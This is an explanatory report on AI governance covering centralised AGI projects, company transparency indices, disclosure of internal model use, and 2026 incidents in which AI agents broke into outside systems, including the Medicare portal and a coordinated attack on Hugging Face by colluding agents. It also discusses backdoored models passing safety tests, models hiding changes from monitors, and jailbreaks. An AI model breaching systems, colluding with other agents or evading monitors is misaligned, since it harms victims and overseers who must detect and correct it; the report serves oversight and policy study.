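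This assumes that the thefts are independent and that any stolen model is equally harmful. Davidson and Hadshar also think a central project would attract more determined attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. It wouldn't necessarily have fewer people to bribe or deceive either, since three companies with 100 employees each might become a government project with 1,000.

They conclude that centralisation would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal and would have an even stronger motive. They suggest that the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. One of them expects the government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard. An international project would be harder to secure than a national one because its staff would come from many countries and, Bostrom warns, might have diplomatic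 protection.

### Bostrom's private alternative

Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2013 race model, proposes "open global investment", in which one or more private companies develop AGI under government safety rules and sell shares to people, pension funds, charities and foreign states around the world. Each country might be limited to, say, 20% of the shares. Rivals of the United States would then have something to gain if an American company succeeded, and slightly less reason to race or sabotage it.

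Bostrom's illustration has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with the third going to founders and other key parties. If a company issued 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, the 10 shares in the third class would carry 1% of the profit and about 85% of the votes. A few people could therefore control a company with very broad ownership, though Bostrom says that ideally both ownership and control should be widespread.

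He argues that his model would still be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares them by their Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92 by his estimate, and a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. Both are extremely unequal, and the comparison leaves out the extra power that the United States would keep under his model as regulator and tax collector. People in poor countries would have very little influence in either case.

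Under this model, the host government would have to promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. But it would keep the right to block unsafe products and even halt development. Foreign investors might struggle to tell a genuine safety order from an attempt to take control, and the government would have every reason to describe an attempt to take control as a safety order.

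Bostrom would make a seizure harder by placing data centres in several countries and sharing out keys to them. For example, nine countries might each send a signed message at regular intervals, and the data centres would keep running as long as at least four messages arrived. At least six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the data centres down. This avoids the single-country veto in Forethought's design. But a shutdown would destroy the value of the countries' own investment, so the host might doubt that they would go through with it.

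Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique*, collects objections to the model. Some critics point out that China limits foreign investment and tightly controls its companies, and that even the United States may be unable to make credible promises. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely countries are to adopt the model, not whether it is desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows investors trust the country to pay. Bonds seem a weak comparison, since a government could gain much more by seizing AGI than by refusing to repay a loan. Other critics say the model does too little about rogue AI or misuse. Bostrom thinks governments could add measures against these, but accepts that a pause would fit better in a different proposal. The commentator Wei Dai objects that the model rewards company leaders and early investors for having increased the danger.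 Bostrom is open to higher taxes, but not to rates near 100%.

Bostrom isn't very confident in the model, and calls it "basically the status quo". If OpenAI and Anthropic go public as planned, reality will move closer to it, but a listing alone won't stop a government from taking over a company. The model also leaves open how many companies there should be. A single company whose competitors were suppressed by the government would bring back most of the dangers of a central project.

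### Which safeguards answer which danger

No government or international body was publicly known to run a frontier AI project when Bostrom wrote in 2025, so the precedents come from other fields.

| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | Where people have tried something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | One faction or state taking control | Intelsat had a two-tier board, with one vote per country in one tier |
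| Inspectors from outside the project | Mistakes and hidden misconduct | US officials work inside defence contractors' facilities |
| A separate internal risk team | Managers approving their own work | Hastings-Woodhouse proposes it for AI |
| Several holders of keys or weights | Theft, or seizure by the host state | Forethought and Bostrom propose it for AI |
| Training separated from sales | Control over how everyone uses AI | Davidson and Hadshar propose it for AI |
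| Plans for an internal power grab | A coup by the project's own leaders | Hastings-Woodhouse proposes them for AI |

The precedents are only partly reassuring. Intelsat's members could share power without worrying that a satellite network would help one of them rule the rest. Defence inspectors check production, quality and compliance on behalf of the government, so they can catch a careless contractor but offer no protection against the government itself. A central AI project would need some inspectors who answer to a court, a legislature or another country.

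Plans for responding to an internal power grab have a similar weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the project's own geopolitics division draft them. If the project's leaders tried to seize power, they could ignore the plans or fire the people who wrote them, unless someone outside the project already had a copy and the authority to act on it.

Security can also hinder oversight. Every outside inspector is another person a spy could recruit, and dividing a project into secret compartments leaves few people able to see the whole. During the Manhattan Project, according to Bostrom, only a handful of congressional leaders knew that it existed, and even they learned very little. Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the bomb project until he became president after Roosevelt's death.

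## What outsiders learn about the models companies use and sell

Legislators would find it hard to see into a central project, but outsiders already see only part of what today's companies do. How much they see depends on whether the developer is training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it (if it ever does) or changing it after release.

| Stage | What the developer knows | What it usually publishes | What testers or regulators may get | What hardly anyone outside gets |
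|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data, compute, cost, failed runs | Who supplied the compute | Very little | The data, or the size of the run |
| Internal use | Tasks, logs, near misses | Scattered remarks in later documents | Interviews, selected documents, sometimes the model | Full logs, and how much of the model's work people check |
| Release | All its test results | Test scores and terms of use | Early access, sometimes to non-public safeguards | The means to repeat the tests |
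| Updates | What changed, and how people use the model | A list of changes | Incident reports, where a law requires them | Detailed figures on use |

### Training, release and updates

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on what companies publish. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others can build products. The researchers asked 100 questions about the flagship models of 13 companies. Of the 100 questions, 34 concern the materials that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use.

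Companies disclose least about training, averaging 9 points out of 34. OpenAI, xAI (the maker of Grok) and Anthropic scored three at most. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, revealed how much compute their final training run took. The developers of the models that probably used the most compute say the least about it, so Epoch AI has to label its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. A government that wanted to limit training compute could not rely on published figures to tell who was over the limit. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies treat their compute as a competitive advantage.

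At release, 12 of the 13 companies published scores for what their model could do, but only two published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much a high score reflects memorization. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and three reported how well their safeguards worked. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to publish more about capabilities than risks, since high capability scores help sell a model, while bad risk scores could be used to sue them.

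Companies publish some model documentation late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google published its Gemini 2.5 technical report significantly late and that Meta published none for Llama 4. Llama 4 was open-weight, so anyone could test it, but they would not learn much from testing about how Meta had made it.

Testers with special access learn more. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for forbidden material. The testers found universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past the safeguards on almost any subject, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

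A model's published description can go out of date after release. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, from the American advocacy group ARI, calls this "documentation drift". In 2024, for example, Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published better test scores without explaining what had changed. Developers found this so confusing that many began calling the new version Claude 3.6. All 13 companies in the 2025 index published a list of changes, but six had no published system for numbering and retiring versions. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model, although Anthropic had published an analysis of a million conversations.

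### Models that work inside the company first

A company's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, partly because companies are cautious. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company while staff test and refine them.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers, and a model that can do some of the researchers' work may be worth more used internally than sold. Selling it would give competitors the same help. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts that companies will increasingly hold back their best systems, and that some may never reach the public.

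Internal use has grown since then. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development. By the company's own figure, its staff had become four times as productive on average with an early version. The prediction that companies would stop selling their best models looks weaker so far, because they need the revenue. Anthropic held Mythos back for months but eventually released a version.

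Oversight that begins at a model's release misses what happens in the months before it. Stix and colleagues note that the internal version of a model may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get, so tests of the product may not describe it. Staff can also give a model work that no customer could, such as changing the code that trains its successor. A misaligned or sabotaged model could plant errors in that code, long before anyone tests the successor. The testers might well miss the effects, since researchers showed in 2024 that a model can pass safety tests and still misbehave when it meets a particular trigger.

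Stix and colleagues worry most that a model might secretly pursue its own aims while doing a company's research, or that a company might gain enormous power from automated research before any government noticed. Either could happen even if the company had no customers. AI Frontiers makes a comparison with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which governments inspect even though the laboratories don't sell anything.

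### What a company could disclose about internal use

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, turn this concern into a list of questions. They include any model that does sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even if customers can buy it too. This seems sensible, because a model doesn't become harmless to the training code on the day it goes on sale. Their questions fall into four categories:

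- Capabilities: how the model differs from those on sale, how it scores on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
- Usage: which tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors the model, whether testers have tried to get dangerous actions past the monitors, and how the model scores on tests for misalignment.
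- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, what happens after worrying behaviour, and how often the rules change.

Readers need the categories together to judge risk. A very capable model that only answers staff questions poses a different risk from a weaker one that edits training code overnight. If a company published only test scores, readers could not tell which of these risks its model posed.

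Companies already answer some of these questions. Anthropic disclosed that it spent 24 hours stress-testing Mythos Preview, the early version, before allowing wide internal use. OpenAI has described how it monitors its coding agents. But companies choose when and how to disclose this information, and they often do so in a document about a product, which may leave out work that didn't contribute to that product.

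Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. They admit that a company would have to judge what counts as significant, and that frequent reports might tempt it to rush them. They suggest that a company that won't answer everything start with how the model's abilities differ from those of public models, which behaviours the company watches for, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the training process people review.

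Outside checks on internal use are new. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR has also published the first assessment of internal risk across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each voluntarily gave it access to their most capable internal models, so the assessment is weak evidence of what a less willing company would show.

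### Two attempts to score the companies

The Transparency Index gives a company one point for each question it answers well enough in its disclosures. Two researchers score every answer separately (in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time) and then let the company respond. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent.

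The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how safely they behave as well as on what they publish. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade each company from A to F in each area, judging for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades.

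| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Change since 2024 | Safety Index, July 2026 | Previous grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Rose | – | – |
| Writer | 72 | Rose | – | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 41 | −6 | C | C |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | C | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | F | D |
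| Meta | 31 | −29 | D+ | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | D− | D− |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | F | New |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | – | – |
| xAI | 14 | New | F | D |
| Z.ai | – | – | D− | D |

The transparency totals for Writer, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI come from Aigazine, a news site. Averaging them with the researchers' own totals for the other nine companies gives 40.69, which matches the average in the paper.

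That average was 58 in 2024, but the two years aren't comparable. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. They also added four companies that scored badly. Without those four, the 2025 average would be 49. Cooperation did fall, however. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. Some companies also clearly withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and then stopped.

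The Safety Index changed less between editions, with two new indicators and one new reviewer, so a fall from D to F probably means more than OpenAI's drop from C+ to C. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments are eroding before governments have replaced them. The grades predate the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' response to it.

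The Safety Index gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, while the Transparency Index gave it 46 out of 100, because the two assess different things. The Safety Index gives credit for publishing a model's instructions and intended behaviour, reporting incidents and talking openly about extreme risks. The Transparency Index has many more questions about data, compute and cost, where Anthropic discloses almost nothing. Openness also does not mean that a company is ready for what it is building. Anthropic got a D+ for preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and no company did better.

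### A good score for a bad document

Both indices depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute says that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just describes its practices poorly. It couldn't grade spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. On the Transparency Index, a false answer could earn the same point as a true one unless the scorers happened to know it was false.

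Companies can also raise their scores by cooperating with the evaluators. After seeing their first results in the Transparency Index, companies clarified or added to their answers on about 19 questions each, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points on average. This is good if the information is new and useful, but a low score may partly reflect a policy team that had little time to respond. A company's Safety Index score depends partly on whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe, though a company could reasonably disagree with that call and still run careful tests.

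### What secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. The most serious is the risk of theft, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would also help a thief. A thief would rather have the newest internal model than one already on sale, and the defences are not reassuring. The research organisation RAND ranks security from level 1, which stops amateur hackers, to level 5, which would stop the most capable states. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with level 2. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

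Disclosure can also help people misuse a model, most obviously if a company describes a jailbreak before fixing it. Competitors could learn from information about related models that a company has a large training run under way, long before it releases the new model. If they learn that a rival has moved much of its compute to internal research, they might feel pressure to do the same.

Outsiders need a test's prompts to repeat it, but published prompts may end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test worthless. A misaligned model might also learn how to avoid a monitor from a published description of it. A company that had to publish every fault it found might look less hard for them.

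Some of these worries about disclosure are easy to overstate. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index described how they prevent theft of their models. They included Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not answering other questions. IBM let outsiders examine its training data, but it estimated the entire cost of its model at $10 million, and a company with a frontier model has much more to lose.

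### Different information for different audiences

Charnock and colleagues answer that a company could publish a general summary and give the sensitive details only to regulators or to auditors who had signed confidentiality agreements. It could also delay publishing some facts until they were of little use to competitors. Banks and manufacturers already share documents with auditors confidentially. Stix and colleagues similarly want companies to give selected government agencies a description of each advanced system before staff start using it.

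Confidential disclosure addresses concerns about theft and trade secrets well, provided that the recipients can protect what they receive. It does less to address fear of embarrassment, since a company with weak safeguards may not want even a regulator to know about them. That is a poor reason to let the company withhold the information.

A confidential report can be as wrong as a public one. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That seems optimistic, since the record only hurts a company if somebody discovers the truth. Charnock and colleagues also let companies decide, for now, which details to make public and which to keep confidential.

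### One finding, reported three ways

Suppose that a company uses an unreleased model to write code for its next training run, while a separate program monitors the model for forbidden changes. Testers tell the model to hide such a change in 200 trials, and the monitor misses six of them, or 3%. The example is invented, but a company could divide the information like this:

| Audience | What it receives | What it can do |
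|---|---|---|
| The public | A statement that the monitor missed a small share of hidden changes in tests, and that the company has improved it | Compare the statement with later ones, and ask questions |
| An auditor | Records of all 200 trials, the monitor's design, and access to the model and monitor | Check the count and run new trials |
| A government | The 3% figure, how much work the model does, which systems it can reach, any real attempts, and the plan for fixing the monitor | Judge the danger, compare companies, and use whatever legal powers it has |

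The government needs to know how much the model is used because it can't work out how many forbidden changes get through from the 3% figure alone. If the model does 100,000 tasks a day and attempts a forbidden change in one out of every 10,000, it makes 10 attempts a day. A monitor that misses 3% of them will let through about two a week. If the model does only 1,000 tasks a day, the monitor will let through about one a year.

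Suppose the company improves the monitor and runs another 200 trials, and the monitor catches every forbidden change. The public hears that the company has fixed the problem. The auditor can work out that a monitor with a true miss rate of 1.5% would still catch every change in 200 trials about one time in 20 (0.985²⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05). At 100,000 tasks a day, such a monitor would let through about one forbidden change a week, so the auditor might ask for several thousand more trials or a search of the real logs.

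None of the three reports requires a copy of the model's weights, and the public statement contains almost nothing useful to a thief or a rival. But if the company had left its worst trials out of the records, all three would understate the danger, and the auditor would probably have to run new trials to find out.

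## How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with internet access. Most of the known cases happened while the companies were training or testing their models, which is when outsiders see least. The cases give a rough measure of the disclosure delay, the time between an incident and when those affected, a government or the public learn of it.

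The table lists them by date of event where there is one. A dash marks a missing date.

| Developer and who was affected | Event | Developer found it | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Delays | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | 91 to 120 days from the earliest event to the public | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | – | – | September | Three to five months from event to public | The press, then Google |
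| OpenAI: Medicare, Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 54 days to detection, 29 more to notice, 14 more to the public | OpenAI told the government, and the Prime Minister told the public |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | The victim already knew | 16 July | 5 days from the start to the public, 9 to the developer's discovery | Hugging Face |
| Meta | – | – | – | 5 August | – | Meta |
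| OpenAI: New South Wales | – | By live monitoring | Within 48 hours | By October | 2 days or less to notice, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI told the state |

The attack on Hugging Face happened later than the other dated cases but became public first, because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

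OpenAI had plenty of evidence on its own machines, but a company can have a detailed record of an incident and not know about it if nobody has read the record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The two reports came out on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began.

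Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covers the next disclosure, in which Anthropic blamed the breaches on misconfigured tests. According to Infobae, Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs after the Hugging Face attack. That search may well have uncovered the breaches. Meta made its own disclosure six days after Anthropic's.

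Google confirmed its case only after a press report. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, describes this case as the first known one of an AI escaping a controlled test into real systems. But Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, a month before Google's. Claims about which incident came first are unreliable when companies disclose incidents months late and out of order. Without the missing dates, outsiders also cannot tell whether a company was slow to detect an incident or slow to disclose it.

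### The Medicare case

The Medicare case is the best documented, largely because an Australian senator asked for the papers. On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved data that was not public.

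| Date in eastern Australia | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and report it to the national cybersecurity centre | 88 |
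| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office knows | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 97 |

Some accounts date the access to 18 June, the date in California at the time. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) counts from that date to 10 September, but this mixes a Californian date with an Australian one. In either time zone, the gap between access and notification was 83 days. Infobae also dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, a day before the date in the tabled documents.

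The harm seems to have been small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Boston 25 News, that the information has since become public. But OpenAI didn't know how small the harm was until it investigated, and the government couldn't start checking until OpenAI told it about the incident.

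OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It said that an OpenAI model had found and used the weakness, and offered the agency a briefing. Still, someone sorting through the inbox might reasonably have read the email as another report of a flaw to fix. The Guardian later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

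OpenAI also told the public less than it told Services Australia. On 24 September Albanese said that the agent had written files to an internal server, and Novaknown pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not support this. Two weeks earlier, however, OpenAI had told Services Australia by email that the agent had created a small test file on that server. Albanese and OpenAI may have been describing the same file, but readers could not have known this until journalists obtained the email.

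Albanese made the incident public in a speech at the United Nations, as Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Three other government systems may also have been affected. The tabled messages show that officials had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. OpenAI and the government therefore knew about the incident for several days before the public did.

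### Nobody was watching

More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI discovered the incident, in a retrospective review of what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

Searching that many records afterwards is slow. Even a filter that wrongly flagged only one harmless run in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms per billion runs for people to look into, and a real incident could sit among them for weeks. If an alarm goes off during a run, staff can stop the run and look at it while the circumstances are still fresh.

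Services Australia learned about the access from OpenAI, whereas Hugging Face discovered the attack on it within days. Hundreds of agents are easier to notice than one agent looking for statistics, so relying on victims to detect attacks probably works better for large attacks than for small ones.

OpenAI has since started to monitor its models in real time. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now sounds if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed OpenAI to give a much faster warning in New South Wales, where one of its agents had got into a research database at the state's crime statistics office. OpenAI says it notified the state government within 48 hours, according to Infobae.

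Live monitoring can't explain the whole difference between two days and 83 days. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited 29 days after it knew before giving notice. With the same wait, notice would have taken about a month even if an alarm had gone off instantly. OpenAI must also have become quicker to tell people, perhaps because of the criticism over the Medicare case. The evidence is the company's own account of one case, and the 48 hours may be counted from the alarm rather than the access.

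### The company knew but did not have to tell

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some of that work was necessary, because OpenAI had found activity on several government sites and would have wanted to know what its agent had seen before alarming anyone.

But Services Australia confirmed the weakness four days after finding the email, with a weekend in between, although it started out knowing much less. OpenAI could also have sent a short warning in August and the details in September. The agency could then have protected the portal while OpenAI finished its investigation.

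No rule required it to do either. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that notifying was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it.

A company that can choose when to report an incident has reasons to wait. After OpenAI reported the incident, ministers publicly asked whether the company had broken the law, a question it would have avoided by saying nothing. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting an incident that Services Australia might never have found.

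OpenAI may also have had a better way to reach the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a story compiled partly by AI, reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived. If that is right, they met more than three weeks after OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, though nothing in the story suggests that Altman knew about it by then.

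### The government was not ready to hear it

The remaining nine days passed inside the Australian government. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). They missed the email on the day it arrived and found it after 35 and a half hours.

Services Australia then took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real. That day it reported the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency that runs the national cybersecurity centre. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned four days later that an AI agent had broken into a government website.

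IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* reports that in 2024 the national auditor had already found the design of Services Australia's procedures for investigating and responding to cyber incidents only "partly effective".

Australia had a cybersecurity centre, a coordinator and an AI institute that could have received the warning, and OpenAI wrote to none of them. But nobody had told developers which one to contact about a rogue agent, or told Services Australia how quickly to pass on such a message. A designated contact would have fixed both problems at little expense.

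Changing one delay at a time shows how much each mattered:

| If OpenAI had | Days until the Prime Minister's office knew |
|---|---|
| Acted as it did | 92 |
| Noticed at once, but taken 29 days to report | 38 |
| Taken 54 days to notice, but reported within two | 65 |
| Noticed at once and reported within two days | 11 |

All four rows leave the government's nine days unchanged. Better monitoring would have saved more time than a faster report. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't shorten the time before discovery, and on its own it slightly favours companies that don't search their logs. But with monitoring and no duty to report, Australia would have waited more than a month.

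### What the Australian review recommended

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and said it accepted all of them, but it has not released the findings or the report. Outsiders therefore have to infer the review's account of what went wrong from its recommendations.

Bot Mutiny quotes several of the recommendations from the government's document, and EconoTimes and HeadTopics describe others:

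- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers who come forward.
- Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and an offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.
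- Government agencies should get clearer instructions about how to report and escalate cyber incidents.
- Agencies should strengthen their basic defences, train staff about AI, and make fewer systems reachable from the internet.
- The AI Safety Institute should consider what capacity it needs to do technical research and evaluate models.
- Agencies in charge of national crisis plans should report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover.

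The recommendations fit the delays fairly well. Mandatory reporting would address the 29-day delay, and clearer instructions to agencies would address the nine-day one. None of them directly calls for developers to monitor their agents, which would have saved the most time, although a company facing prosecution for failing to prevent harm would have a good reason to do so. Including near misses is sensible because a blocked attempt can reveal the same fault in a model as a successful one, and is less embarrassing for the company.

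Recommendations 4 and 8 create opposing incentives, because protection encourages a developer to report while the threat of prosecution encourages it to keep quiet. They can work together if the law protects developers that report promptly and punishes only those that were reckless or concealed what happened. The published text does not define the boundary between the two groups.

Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". However, the recommendation is only that the government consider such a rule, and EconoTimes points out that it creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

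The review was also not independent. The Prime Minister's department ran it with several other bodies, including the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Services Australia had missed OpenAI's email, so it was helping to judge a response that included its own mistake. Ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" when they released the recommendations. The emails showing how slowly officials had passed on the news within the government came out 13 days later, and only because a senator had asked for them.

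### Incidents that nobody found

All these cases came to light because somebody looked or somebody talked. They can't tell us how many others there were.

Anthropic told the Australian parliament that its log search found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is mildly reassuring, but outsiders don't know what the search could detect. Both companies were also still adding to their lists of incidents months after they began searching. Anthropic disclosed breaches at three organisations in July and a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). OpenAI revealed six more instances of misaligned behaviour in September, shortly before the Medicare case became public, as ITPro notes.

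OpenAI's security team recorded the June Medicare incident within 23 days of tracing the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Hugging Face's alertness led OpenAI to find the earlier incident, which the victim had missed. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the July attack, the June incident might still be unknown.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and it could in principle work for AI incidents too. Suppose developers find 10 incidents in their logs, victims independently notice 5, and 2 are on both lists. The developers have then found 40% of the incidents that victims noticed. If they also found 40% of all incidents, the total is 25. The two lists together contain 13, so 12 remain unknown.

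These numbers are invented, and the method assumes that the two searches are independent. They probably aren't, because both sides notice large, noisy attacks more easily. This would inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low. Nobody could use this method on the 2026 cases, because it needs full lists from developers and victims, and there are too few public cases to replace those lists.

Counting known incidents is also a poor way to compare companies. OpenAI has the most rows in the table, which may mean that its agents are less safe, that it runs more of them, or that it has searched harder and been caught more often. A developer may have no known incidents because its agents behave well or because nobody has read their logs.

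### Would one organisation have noticed sooner?

Every developer in these cases was a separate company, so there is no central project to compare them with. A joint project might have done better in some ways. It could have monitored all its agents live as soon as one team found that this worked, whereas separate companies have to learn from each other's disclosures or repeat each other's mistakes. Governments could also have agreed on a contact in advance, because they would have had only one body to deal with.

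But the project would also have had reasons to stay quiet. A government that owned part of it would have had to admit that its agent had broken into another country's website, perhaps while asking that country to trust the project. The outside inspectors such a project would need anyway might have brought incidents to light, as Hugging Face and the press did here. Public ownership wouldn't guarantee speed either, given the Australian government's nine days. The longest delay was the 54 days before anyone noticed, and it happened inside a single company that already had the records it needed.

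## Laws that require developers to disclose

OpenAI could decide when to tell Australia about the Medicare incident because no law set a deadline. Disclosure laws take away that choice by requiring developers to publish some information and send other information to officials, mostly without limiting what developers may build.

How a disclosure law works depends on whom it covers, what event triggers the duty to report, what the developer must report, to whom, how fast, who checks the report, and what the penalty is for violations. A gap in one of these can make the others useless. For instance, a 24-hour deadline has no effect if the law defines "incident" too narrowly to cover the ones that occur.

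### California's law and its successors

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute used for later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Only the Attorney General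 can sue for violations.

The duty to follow the framework makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding. But the company can lawfully change those promises, and even weaken them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

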